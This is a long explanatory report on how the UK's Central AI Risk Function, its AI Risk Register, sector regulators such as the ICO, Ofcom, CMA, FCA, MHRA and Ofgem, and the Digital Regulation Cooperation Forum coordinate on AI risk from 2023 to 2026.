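# How the UK's Central AI Risk Function works with sector regulators and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

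## What the Central AI Risk Function does and why it depends on regulators

The Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) is a team of UK civil servants who identify, assess and monitor the risks artificial intelligence poses to the country. The government set it up in autumn 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge of AI policy. The team keeps a list of these risks, the AI Risk Register, and works with other departments to make the risks less likely or less harmful. It cannot inspect a company, fine it or order it to withdraw a product. Those powers, where they exist, belong mostly to regulators, the public bodies that oversee particular industries or kinds of harm.

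Much of CAIRF's work therefore ends with a request to another body. From 2024 ministers tried several ways to get government and regulators to work together on AI. They asked regulators to publish their plans by the end of April 2024 and promised a steering committee of officials and regulators. They also funded an advice service for companies, which four regulators ran through a joint body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). All of this followed from a decision the government made before CAIRF existed.

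### Regulating AI through existing regulators

The UK government set out that decision in March 2023 in a white paper, a formal statement of policy proposals. It would not create a single AI regulator. Existing regulators would deal with AI wherever it turned up in the fields they already oversaw, so that diagnostic software stayed with the medicines regulator and a bank's lending model with the financial one. To keep them roughly in step, the white paper gave them five cross-sectoral principles to interpret and apply within their remits:

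- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability, so that people know when they are dealing with AI and can understand how it works
- fairness, which includes avoiding discrimination
- accountability and governance, so that it is clear who answers for a system
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful outcome and seek a remedy

The principles have no legal force of their own. Many respondents to the government's consultation saw benefits in a statutory duty on regulators to consider the principles. Ministers declined to introduce one for now. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's reply to the consultation, gave adaptability as the reason. The department wrote to 13 regulators, and to a product safety office inside another ministry, asking each for an update on its approach to AI and letting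 them decide the form and content.

Six of those regulators matter most here:

- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection and freedom of information law.
- Ofcom, the Office of Communications, regulates telecoms, broadcasting and post, and enforces the Online Safety Act.
- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer protection law across the economy.
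- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of financial firms and markets.
- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices, including software that counts as a device.
- Ofgem, the Office of Gas and Electricity Markets, regulates energy companies in Great Britain.

The approach survived the change of government in July 2024. A year later, the Labour minister Feryal Clark repeated in a written answer to Parliament that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Her successor, Kanishka Narayan, called the regime "primarily sector-led" in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could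 block an AI system before deployment, Narayan pointed to the legal conditions on automated decision-making, but said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release.

That makes early warning, the part of its job that CAIRF can do without legal powers, more valuable, but it also limits what a warning can achieve, because there may be no regulator able to act on it in time. In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed among the gaps the lack of statutory powers for access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

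### Origin, staff and tasks

On 19 September 2023 the UK government told Parliament that DSIT had established "a central AI risk function" (CAIRF). It would identify, measure and monitor existing and emerging AI risks, using expertise from government, industry and academia, and look for gaps in the government's approach. One of its named sources was the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research group studying the most advanced models. That November ministers announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, which was later renamed the AI Security Institute. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the institute would give CAIRF up-to-date information on frontier AI. Both bodies sat in DSIT, but their roles differ, as CAIRF combines the institute's findings from testing models with information from other sources to maintain an overall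 picture of AI risk.

By February 2024, DSIT had recruited a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law. CAIRF owned and managed the register, according to a written answer from the same month, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024).

The fullest public description came that April, when Donelan (2024), then the Secretary of State, replied to a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The committee had complained that the government was relying on sector regulators while "being too slow to give them the tools". Donelan wrote that CAIRF provided a single government view of AI risks and coordinated the effort to reduce them. Its staff by then included policy officials, machine learning experts, lawyers, economists and engineers. They looked at technical and social weaknesses in all types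 of AI system, from development through to deployment, and at the effects further downstream.

Donelan also called the team "a driving force for mitigating those risks across Whitehall" (central government) and wrote that its mix of skills helped it to advocate in government and industry. "Advocate" is a fair word, because a team without powers has to persuade people, either by knowing more than they do or by having ministers' support.

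Labour kept the arrangement. In September 2024, Clark (2024) confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence* that CAIRF was still maintaining the register. In January 2025, SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) summarised the government's description of CAIRF as a team that worked with the AI Safety Institute and helped departments reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks.

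### CAIRF's place in the central function

CAIRF was one part of what DSIT called its central function, the activities meant to keep the regulator-led approach coherent. DSIT listed eight strands of this work in February 2024, and Donelan grouped them into six that April. The table shows how the two lists correspond.

| Part of the central function (April 2024) | What DSIT planned under it (February 2024) |
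|---|---|
| Risk assessment and monitoring: this is CAIRF | Monitor risks across sectors, build the AI Risk Register, judge whether action by government and regulators works |
| Regulator coordination | Set up the steering committee, issue guidance on the five principles, work with the DRCF |
| Regulator capabilities and powers | Give regulators £10 million for skills and tools, review gaps in their powers and remits |
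| Monitoring and evaluation | Develop measures of whether the whole framework works |
| Support for innovators | Fund the AI and Digital Hub, the DRCF's advice service |
| Research, engagement and public trust | Link regulators to publicly funded research, promote technical standards, survey the public |

Ministers' promises of a steering committee or money for regulators therefore applied to DSIT's central function, not to CAIRF. The distinction is less clear in one area. Donelan described CAIRF as coordinating the effort to reduce risks "in partnership with" regulators, among others, while a separate strand of work coordinated the regulators themselves. On paper, the first deals with particular risks and the second with how regulators apply the principles, but an official at the FCA might reasonably have been unsure which to contact.

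### How a risk moves through the register

The ministerial answers and DSIT's 2024 paper give most of the steps, but no single public document sets out the whole procedure. To illustrate the steps, suppose a software company launches a chatbot that tells people where to put their pension savings, and it recommends unsuitable, high-fee products to many of them.

CAIRF first has to learn of the risk, perhaps from a regulator, an academic, the AI Security Institute or another department. Government guidance also encourages departments to keep a log of the risks in their own AI projects and share it with CAIRF, but those logs would not cover a commercial chatbot.

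CAIRF then assesses how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Its scoring method does not appear to be public, but the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which departments use for individual projects, gives an idea of how officials approach such a question. A team rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. A harm with a 20% to 50% chance of happening rates 3 for likelihood. If its impact were 4, one step below catastrophic, the total would be 12 out of 25. According to the toolkit, CAIRF also prepares common risk scenarios and maps their causes, so that teams can address those causes as well as their effects.

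The risk then goes on the register. Donelan described a comprehensive list, ranging from immediate problems such as bias and misuse to catastrophic risks. CAIRF was working with the Cabinet Office to keep the list consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's wider assessment of serious threats. By February 2026, the register included scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, according to another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026).

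CAIRF then identifies a risk owner, the part of government responsible for dealing with the problem. The Home Office, for example, is responsible for crime and national security risks such as fraud and terrorism. DSIT kept responsibility for measures that cut across departments. For the pensions chatbot, the natural owner would be the Treasury, which makes policy on financial services, but the FCA supervises the firms. A 2024 answer from DSIT left it unclear whether regulators can also be owners, because it referred to "risk owning departments, agencies and regulators".

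Whoever owns it, the chatbot lands on several desks at once:

- The FCA would ask whether the company is giving regulated investment advice, and whether it has permission to do so.
- The ICO would ask how the chatbot handles details of people's income, debts and health.
- The CMA would take an interest if the company misled customers about fees or about who pays for the recommendations.
- Ofcom's position depends on how the product works. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that chatbots with no contact between users and no live search fell outside the Online Safety Act.

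CAIRF's remaining tasks are to monitor the risk and to look for gaps. DSIT wanted the team to evaluate whether action by government and regulators was working, and the register to reveal risks that fall "across or in between the remits of regulators". In the invented case, the FCA could conclude that the chatbot offers only general information and the ICO could conclude that its data handling is lawful, but the customers would still lose money.

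Closing a gap of that kind requires new powers, which usually require legislation. Ministers have already sought such powers for chatbots, though to address different harms. They decided that the Online Safety Act might not cover some chatbots and sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring them in. Narayan said this gap was found by examining online safety harm by harm and through conversations in Parliament. He did not mention the register, so the episode is not evidence that the register helps find gaps, though CAIRF may have contributed in ways that were not public.

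### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

The four regulators in the pensions example could already talk to one another through the DRCF. The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom formed it in July 2020 because all three kept facing questions about the same online companies, and the FCA joined as a full member in 2021. The forum lets them plan joint work, share expertise and compare how they interpret overlapping rules.

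The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has no legal powers of its own. It cannot investigate a company or overrule any of its four members, each of which remains responsible for its own statutory duties. If the FCA and the ICO disagreed about a chatbot, the forum could only bring them together to discuss it.

The DRCF's other limit is its membership. The MHRA and Ofgem are not members, so the forum lacks the lead regulator for a chatbot that interprets medical scans or for software that balances an electricity network. Of the 14 bodies that DSIT asked for updates in 2024, ten were not members. Donelan pointed to other channels, including an ICO working group on AI and cooperation between the financial regulators. Still, the DRCF was the one DSIT chose to fund for its advice service, and its reach is narrower than that of CAIRF, which covers the whole economy.

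### Whether the register is public

In February 2024, DSIT promised a targeted consultation on the register that year and said the finished version would be "a single source of truth on AI risks" for regulators, departments and external groups to use. When an MP asked how many risks were on it, DSIT gave no number but replied that publication would "commence from Spring 2024". Donelan already described the plan slightly differently in her April letter, writing that CAIRF would consult on its "risk framework" in the spring.

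In December 2024, after the general election, a peer asked whether the new government would introduce the register. Vallance (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the register had existed since 2023 and that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks. That answer is hard to reconcile with publication having begun in the spring.

No part of the register appears to have been published since, and there is no public record of the consultation. The consultation may still have happened, because a targeted consultation goes to chosen participants and need not be public. Regulators may also see the register privately. But outsiders cannot check which risks are on it, who owns them or whether CAIRF has found a gap, so they cannot tell how much the register has influenced any regulator.

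### CAIRF after the break-up of DSIT

In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, lists AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute as moving to the Cabinet Office. Science went to an enlarged business department and online safety to the culture department. The fact sheet has no entry for the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF). The Cabinet Office seems the most likely home for it, since AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went there, but this is a guess.

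The government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published on 8 September 2026, still places CAIRF in DSIT, weeks after the decision to abolish the department. This is weak evidence that the team carried on unchanged, because officials may have copied the sentence from the Cabinet Office's *Purpose of the Toolkit*, an undated version of the same guidance that has nearly the same wording. The toolkit's phrase "Central AI Risk Toolkit Team" doesn't look like a new name either. The September page also calls the Cyber Assessment Framework a "Cyber Assessment toolkit", which suggests that somebody replaced one word with "toolkit" throughout.

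Government work on AI risk continues. Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, systems that can act on their own. It is unclear how CAIRF would fit with it. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop argued that splitting DSIT's work among three departments would make coordination across government much harder, and noted that the AI minister now answered to two of those departments.

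## What regulators told the government in April 2024

CAIRF needs to know what regulators are doing about an AI risk to judge whether the country is dealing with it. Ministers first sought a written account of this in February 2024, when they wrote to regulators asking them to publish their plans by 30 April.

### The request

Donelan (2024), in *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*, told Ofcom why she was requesting more detail on how regulators would apply the five principles. Industry wanted it so that it could prepare, she wrote, while government needed it to coordinate and civil society needed it to look for gaps. Donelan and Badenoch (2024), in *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*, made the same request to the CMA on 14 February, when Kemi Badenoch was Business Secretary. In all, ministers approached 13 named regulators and the Office for Product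 Safety and Standards.

The UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists four things that ministers wanted each update to cover:

- the steps the regulator was taking in line with the white paper
- AI risks in the sectors it regulated, and what it was doing about them
- its current capability, compared with what it thought it needed
- its plans for the next 12 months

In an annex to the letters, ministers suggested that each regulator report how many people it had working partly or fully on AI, its AI budget, the skills it lacked and where its responsibilities overlapped with those of other regulators. None of this was compulsory. Donelan told Ofcom that, as an independent regulator, it was "best placed to determine" the "form and substance" of its response, and regulators could point to material they had already published.

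All 13 regulators replied. The UK government put their updates on a single page on 1 May, the day after the deadline. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, noted at the time that the product safety office was the only body missing.

### The six updates compared

Ofcom (2024) published first, on 26 March, followed by the FCA's *AI Update* on 22 April and the CMA (2024) on 29 April. The ICO's *Regulating AI* (2024) and the MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) came out on the day of the deadline. Ofgem also published its approach in April, alongside a call for input on AI in the energy sector.

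In the table, "foundation models" are large general-purpose AI models that other companies build products on. A "sandbox" is a scheme that lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision.

| Regulator | Main risks named | Legal powers relied on | Stated capability | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Facial recognition and other biometrics, emotion analysis, children's privacy, online tracking | Data protection law | AI guidance, a risk toolkit, a sandbox and advice services | Consultations on generative AI; a joint statement with the CMA on foundation models |
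| Ofcom | Deepfakes and other synthetic media, personalised content and prices, network security | Online Safety Act 2023, Communications Act 2003, Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 | Over 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI | Online safety codes; research on detecting synthetic media and finding weaknesses in models |
| CMA | Control of AI markets by a few large firms, algorithms that help firms collude on prices, misleading information | Competition Act 1998, Enterprise Act 2002, consumer law | Over 80 people in its data and technology unit, around 70 in its digital markets unit | An investigation of cloud services; closer scrutiny of AI partnerships and mergers |
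| FCA | Biased treatment or exclusion of customers, reliance on a few technology suppliers, cyber security | Its Principles for Businesses, the Consumer Duty, rules on senior managers | Over 75 data scientists recruited | A third survey of machine learning in finance; possibly an AI sandbox |
| MHRA | Bias against groups of patients, mistakes in using a device, software that changes after sale | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | About 3 full-time equivalent staff on AI devices, rising to about 7.5 | Stricter classification of AI devices; a sandbox called AI Airlock; new guidance |
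| Ofgem | Left largely to its call for input | Existing energy regulation | An internal AI taskforce | Good-practice guidance for the energy sector |

The ICO had the most settled views. According to techUK, it considered that existing data protection law and its own initiatives dealt suitably with the risks of AI. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO explains its strategic approach to AI* lists the guidance the ICO had already published on the subject, including advice on explaining decisions made with AI. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI update* gives the ICO's priorities for 2024/25 as AI in biometric technologies, children's privacy and online tracking. By contrast, techUK called Ofgem's update "light" and expected the call for input to add detail.

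### When each regulator can act

The regulators differed considerably in how early they could step in. In principle, the MHRA can act before a product reaches patients, because software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, counts as a medical device, and its manufacturer must meet legal requirements before selling it. But many AI products were in the lowest risk class at the time, so manufacturers could put them on the market without an independent assessment. The MHRA planned to move many of them into higher classes.

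Financial firms do not usually need the FCA's approval for a particular technology. The FCA matched each of the five principles to rules it already had. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. In banks, insurers and some other large firms, a named senior manager is responsible for each area of the business, and so for any AI used there. A customer who loses out can complain to the firm and then take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge.

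Those rules would cover most of what went wrong with the hypothetical pensions chatbot in the previous section, if a regulated firm ran it. However, the FCA acknowledged that its framework did not specifically address AI transparency or explainability. It relied instead on firms' general duties to deal openly with customers and give them the information they need.

The CMA was waiting for Parliament to pass the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which would let it enforce consumer law directly and impose large fines. The bill would also let the CMA give a very powerful firm "strategic market status", set rules for the firm's conduct and test its algorithms. The CMA could already investigate markets and review mergers, but it warned that some AI partnerships outside the merger rules might still cause problems.

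### Staff numbers that do not compare

The gap between Ofcom's and the MHRA's AI staffing was real, but the regulators' figures measure different things. Ofcom's number of AI experts was about 20 times the MHRA's number of people working on AI devices. The MHRA counted full-time equivalents on that one area of work, and separately estimated that about 15 more were using AI and related tools in its own services. The FCA gave the number of data scientists it had recruited, many of whom may work on detecting scams or market abuse. The CMA's unit of more than 80 included behavioural scientists and digital forensics specialists.

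Ministers let each regulator choose the form of its answer, so no one could add the answers up or rank the regulators by need. DSIT would have learned more about the regulators' capability from a common template with three or four compulsory figures than it did from the updates, although independent regulators might have resented it.

techUK still drew a clear conclusion. It judged the four DRCF members' plans the most comprehensive and the best resourced, and saw "a desperate need for additional resources" at the MHRA and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law. The EHRC had said that it lacked the capacity to meet new demands from AI. The Bank of England's *The Bank and the PRA’s response to DSIT/HMT* (2024) covered banks and insurers. The other updates came from the regulators of workplace safety, nuclear sites, legal services, schools and exams.

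### One risk, three descriptions

Personalised pricing, where a company uses AI to charge each customer a different price, shows why someone needs to read the updates together. Ofcom worried that telecoms companies could discriminate between customers based on their individual characteristics. The CMA was also concerned about vulnerable customers, and about competition, because an established firm could identify the customers most likely to leave and keep a new rival out by offering discounts only to them. The FCA raised a related problem in insurance and lending, where more precise risk assessment benefits some customers and may shut others out of the market.

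A discount of this kind may help the customer who receives it but harm everyone else later, so the regulators might want different remedies. The CMA also warned that burdensome AI rules could leave only the largest firms able to comply, which would reduce competition. A regulator concerned mainly with safety might accept less competition. According to DSIT, the AI Risk Register is meant for weighing such risks across sectors.

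### What the updates reveal about CAIRF

Ofcom promised to "collaborate closely with the Central AI Risk Function" in identifying, measuring and monitoring risks, and included work with the team in its plan for 2024/25. It had already talked to the government about how to set CAIRF up and, partly through the DRCF, about how regulators might work with it. Ofcom also intended to review possible gaps in regulators' powers and coordinate with the government on them where appropriate.

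This is good evidence of early-stage contact between Ofcom and CAIRF. In March 2024, six months after the government announced CAIRF, Ofcom was still describing discussions about how the relationship might work. It did not mention the register or any particular risk that it had passed to CAIRF or received from it.

The CMA, the FCA and the MHRA did not mention CAIRF, its register or the central function. They may still have dealt with the team. Ofcom's account implies that other DRCF members took part in at least some of the discussions, and ministers had not asked about CAIRF in the annex to their letters. But the regulators used these documents to explain how they assessed AI risks and with whom they worked, and the CMA mentioned the DRCF, the ICO and several international networks. If CAIRF had been important to the CMA's work by then, the CMA would probably have mentioned it too.

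Ofgem's *Use of AI within the energy sector call for input* refers to a different part of DSIT, the "Office of AI". Ofgem expected that office to measure how well Ofgem guided energy companies, which is closer to supervising regulators than to assessing risks.

Timing also explains the silence. In the annex, ministers noted that regulators' work on risks was "to be informed in due course" by the government's central AI risk assessment, so regulators wrote their risk analyses before they had CAIRF's. At this stage information flowed mainly from regulators to government, and the updates gave CAIRF 13 sets of risks to compare with its own. The government promised to review the updates as part of its wider work on regulation but did not say which team would do it.

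### The £10 million for regulators

DSIT, not CAIRF, had promised the £10 million to "jumpstart" regulators' AI capabilities. techUK thought the money would help with discrete projects but noted that it did not raise regulators' overall funding. This matters because a regulator cannot easily hire permanent staff with a one-off grant.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May 2024, was harsher. The law firm Wiggin quotes the MPs as calling the money "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge". They calculated that an equal split among the 14 bodies would give each about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. They suggested that the next government consider a one-off or regular levy on industry to fund regulators' work on AI.

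An equal share would have been about £714,000. The comparison with Microsoft shows little about what a regulator needs. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year with overheads, the share would pay for seven people for one year. That would be a small addition for Ofcom, but the MHRA planned to add only four or five people to its AI device work. The share would have covered those posts for about a year and a half, after which the MHRA would have needed more funding. The case for more money therefore depends at least as much on how long the funding lasts and which regulators get it as on the total.

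The equal split was the committee's illustration, not the government's plan, and the government's page of 1 May gave no breakdown by regulator. In its reply to the committee, the government accepted that the fund was not a complete fix. The MHRA's update mentions a separate £10 million, which came from the 2023 Budget, went to the MHRA alone and paid for two of the posts working on AI devices.

### What became of the plans

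Ofcom's plans are the easiest to track, because it has published an update each year. In 2025 it reviewed its list of risks and found that the 2024 risks were still the most relevant, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom’s Strategic Approach to AI, 2025/26*. It also went ahead with its planned research on synthetic media. Ofcom (2026) reported in June that its staff had tested common watermarking schemes, which mark an image as AI-made, and had found how far people could remove the marks. Ofcom used its deepfake research in drafting a code on fraudulent advertising. It was also the first national regulator to open a formal investigation into the chatbot Grok, on the social network X.

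The CMA later got the powers it was waiting for. By March 2026, when it published its *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027*, it had given the first firms strategic market status and was deciding what to require of them, as Wolters Kluwer's *CMA Charts a New Course for 2026/27* explains.

The MHRA had hoped to bring in stronger rules on reporting problems with medical devices, including AI software, by the summer of 2024. The rules came into force in June 2025, about a year late. Ofgem consulted on draft guidance that followed up its 2024 approach and issued the final version in May 2025. The guidance explains how existing rules apply to AI and sets out good practice.

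The FCA's record is more disputed. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance that left consumers exposed to harm. The authorities rejected that description in their replies that April.

In 2024 the FCA's first priority was to understand how firms used AI, and it left new rules for later if the evidence supported them. It has since decided to rely on existing frameworks and does not plan extra regulations for AI. Firms have to obey the existing rules, but because these are general, each firm must work out what they mean for a particular system. Firms may guess wrong on explainability, for example, where the FCA acknowledged a weakness in 2024. The FCA was also still asking basic questions. *Future evolution of AI technology*, part of its Mills Review of how AI may change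 financial services, invited responses until 24 February 2026, with a report to the board due that summer.

By then, ministers had sent another round of letters. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) asked for plans by May 2026 and a progress report every year, which the 2024 letters had not required. In 2024 ministers had asked about risks and capability, but the 2026 template is mostly about helping companies adopt AI, through clearer guidance, approvals that suit frequently updated products, better access to data, and sandboxes. It includes no request for a risk analysis or staff numbers, and does not mention CAIRF.

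The list of recipients had also changed. Kendall and Kyle wrote to 19 regulators, including the ICO, the CMA, the FCA, the MHRA and Ofgem, and new recipients such as the Civil Aviation Authority and the Care Quality Commission. Ofcom was not on the list, although its June update answered a similar government request. The EHRC, which had admitted in 2024 that it was short of capacity, was not on the list either.

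Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, replied to ministers on 1 April and said safe AI innovation had been an area of focus for several years. The ICO (2026) replied on 29 May. It reported progress on its AI and biometrics strategy, which it had launched in June 2025 and which took up one of its 2024 priorities. It also promised a code of practice on AI, guidance on AI agents and a new AI strategy in the following months.

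## The steering committee and the question of who coordinates

A regulator's published plan covers its own work, not who takes the lead when a problem falls within two regulators' remits or who steps in when it falls within none. In the March 2023 white paper, ministers gave the job of coordinating to new central teams in government. By the end of that year, regulators still did not seem to know what had happened to those teams.

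### Confusion in late 2023

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned regulators in November 2023. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), records that Yih-Choung Teh, Ofcom's director of strategy and research, was unclear what "shape" the central support would take. Stephen Almond of the ICO said regulators were "keen to see progress". Both worked for large regulators that belonged to the DRCF, so smaller bodies probably knew less. However, Ofcom reported in March 2024 that it had talked to the government about how to set up CAIRF, so the confusion may have been mainly about the teams meant to support and coordinate regulators.

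On 28 November the same committee questioned Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI. He said that CAIRF scanned for risks, liaised between regulators and advised them on improving their capability (Communications and Digital Committee, transcript of *Large language models*, 2023). Baroness Harding then asked whom regulators should approach for guidance or technical expertise. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the DSIT official in charge of AI regulation, answered that the department had built the risk function first. She said it was still setting up the parts that would support regulators and help them exchange knowledge, which was work Camrose had credited to CAIRF.

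DSIT told the committee that the central teams had 23 staff. Ten worked on risk, and the other 13 worked on AI analysis, coordination with regulators and delivery. The UK has about 90 regulators. By comparison, the DRCF's central unit had about 18 people serving four regulators, though it covered all digital regulation, not just AI.

The House of Lords committee called the pace "inadequate" and blamed the government's choice of priorities. Starting with risk made some sense, since a coordinator needs to know which problems to coordinate on. But the government had already asked regulators to apply the five principles, and they had to begin without the promised help.

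### How regulators saw it

The DRCF's members sounded more confident about working with one another. In October 2023, Will Hayter of the CMA gave the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee an example, recorded in its *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). Google planned to remove third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites, from its Chrome browser. The change was expected to improve privacy, which is the ICO's concern, but the CMA worried that Google would escape the limits it was placing on rival advertisers. The two regulators worked together until the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google, and kept cooperating while the CMA monitored those commitments.

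The CMA and the ICO did this without needing an order, since each had a clear interest in the case and the CMA had the power to act. Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, described similar work with the ICO on video platforms such as TikTok and Snapchat. Kate Jones, who ran the DRCF, called it "connective tissue".

Cooperation of this kind helps less when no regulator has the power to tackle a problem. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Dawes whether Ofcom would regulate deepfakes. She replied that Ofcom could act against broadcasters but had no general remit over disinformation. She wanted a team in government to look for such gaps. Clark objected that it was "impotent" to watch for problems without powers to act on them.

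A central team could have told ministers little new about the deepfake gap. Dawes explained that Parliament had debated disinformation at length and left it out of the Online Safety Bill, partly to protect freedom of expression.

Unintended gaps in regulation are harder for a single regulator to see. When asked whether the CMA had checked its powers, Hayter said it had, "in effect", for competition and consumer protection. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, told MPs that recent AI developments had left no "regulatory lacuna". Both were speaking about their own fields, and they could be right even if problems elsewhere went unnoticed.

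In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that "large swathes" of the economy had little or no regulation, Computer Weekly reported. For instance, nobody comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, and an uneven network of bodies oversaw education and policing. If software wrongly rejects job applicants, the ICO can examine how the employer used their data and the EHRC can enforce discrimination law, but no regulator has overall charge of hiring.

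### The promises of February 2024

DSIT responded to these concerns on 6 February 2024 by promising to set up a steering committee of "government representatives and key regulators" by spring 2024, to support "knowledge exchange and coordination on AI governance". It also promised to work with departments and regulators to analyse gaps in regulators' powers and remits, but set no deadline for this. On the same day, it published initial guidance for regulators on the five principles.

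Later that month, a speaker at a meeting of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (2024), apparently speaking for the government, described the central function as built "around" the steering committee.

DSIT did not say which regulators were "key", who would chair the committee or how often it would meet. A committee limited to the DRCF's four members would have added little except a regular meeting with officials. One that included the MHRA, Ofgem and the EHRC could have filled a gap in coordination with regulators outside the DRCF. It would also have given CAIRF a place to raise a risk from its register, such as the hypothetical pensions chatbot, and ask the regulators concerned to agree who would deal with it.

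In its April reply to the Lords committee, the UK government (2024) described the same order of work as Greenhalgh had in November, with risk assessment first and coordination structures afterwards.

Camrose had given a reason to doubt committees of this kind. He told the Lords, when explaining why the government had closed the AI Council, a panel of outside advisers, that quarterly meetings had slowed officials down because they were always preparing for the next one or responding to the last. Officials may have come to feel the same about a steering committee, but nothing public shows that they did.

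### Whether the committee should direct regulators

In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for a stronger steering committee than DSIT had promised. The MPs argued that AI would blur the boundaries between regulators and confuse consumers, companies and the regulators themselves. They wanted the steering committee to be able to give guidance on overlapping remits and, "where necessary, direction". They also wanted the gap analysis to include proposals for joint investigations, a simpler way for one regulator to refer a case to another, and more information sharing.

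The pensions chatbot shows why a power to direct regulators might appeal. Suppose the FCA expects the company to learn a lot about each customer's finances before recommending a fund, while the ICO thinks the company is collecting more personal data than it needs. If the two regulators cannot agree, the company may not be able to satisfy both. A committee with that power could settle the disagreement, which the DRCF could not do.

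The main objection to letting the committee direct regulators is that it would weaken their independence. Parliament gave each regulator its own duties, partly so that ministers could not interfere in decisions about particular companies. A committee that included government representatives and could instruct the FCA would weaken that protection, especially when a decision concerned a company whose investment ministers were trying to attract. Ministers can also create a committee without legislation, but it cannot override duties that Parliament has set in law, so giving it the power to direct regulators would require an Act.

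The MPs wanted direction "whilst respecting the independence" of regulators, but did not say how to do both. A committee that settled overlaps between regulators would have no power over companies, so *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, overstates when it concludes that such a body would be an AI regulator "in all but name". The committee would still have moved some authority to the centre, which the government had set out to avoid.

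Regulators could probably have gained most of the benefit of coordination without a committee directing them. The committee could have published a list of shared risks with a lead regulator for each, and asked any regulator that departed from the list to explain why. Referrals and joint investigations depend more on agreement between regulators than on having someone in charge. Sharing information can be harder, because the law restricts what some regulators may disclose.

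### A duty to consider the principles

The government also had to decide whether to put the five principles into law. In the 2023 white paper, it had expected to legislate to require regulators to have "due regard" to them. Regulators would then have to consider the principles when making decisions, but could still decide that something else mattered more.

The Commons committee wanted a short bill for this purpose in November 2023. In December, Donelan told the MPs that a government legislating on AI would surely want to tackle other issues too, according to a UK Parliament transcript. "Rushing to legislate will not help anybody," she said. About two weeks earlier, Camrose had been more definite, telling the Lords he suspected that binding requirements on "both the regulators and the regulated" would come eventually.

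In February 2024 DSIT kept the principles non-statutory and promised to review the decision. The review would draw on the plans regulators published that April and on the gap analysis of their powers.

Dawes supported the non-statutory approach. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the principles gave regulators a common language, but that she was not sure how putting them into law would help with deepfakes. Ofcom would still need Parliament to give it a specific responsibility. She was right that a duty to consider principles creates no new powers. Such a duty might have made more difference to a regulator that paid little attention to AI, because courts and parliamentary committees could then have asked how it had weighed the principles. The EHRC was already short of capacity, and a duty without extra money might only have added to the strain.

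The House of Lords committee wanted the main regulators to have standard powers to obtain information about AI systems and audit them, with penalties large enough to deter serious wrongdoing. It had found that regulators' powers to punish varied widely, which meant similar failures might bring very different consequences in different sectors. It also asked the central teams to publish guidance on problems that belong to no single regulator. The Royal Academy of Engineering had named accuracy, interpretability and bias as examples.

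### What became of the committee and the gap analysis

In its report of 28 May 2024, the Commons committee still described the steering committee as something the government "has said it will establish". Gilbert + Tobin, summarising that report, wrote that the government "has established" it, but the firm seems to have misread the tense.

No list of members, terms of reference or minutes for the committee appears to be public. It may still have met, perhaps under another name, since officials often hold regular meetings with regulators without publishing papers. Or the general election of July 2024 could have ended the plan before it began. Either way, companies and the public could not have used the committee to find out which regulator was responsible for what.

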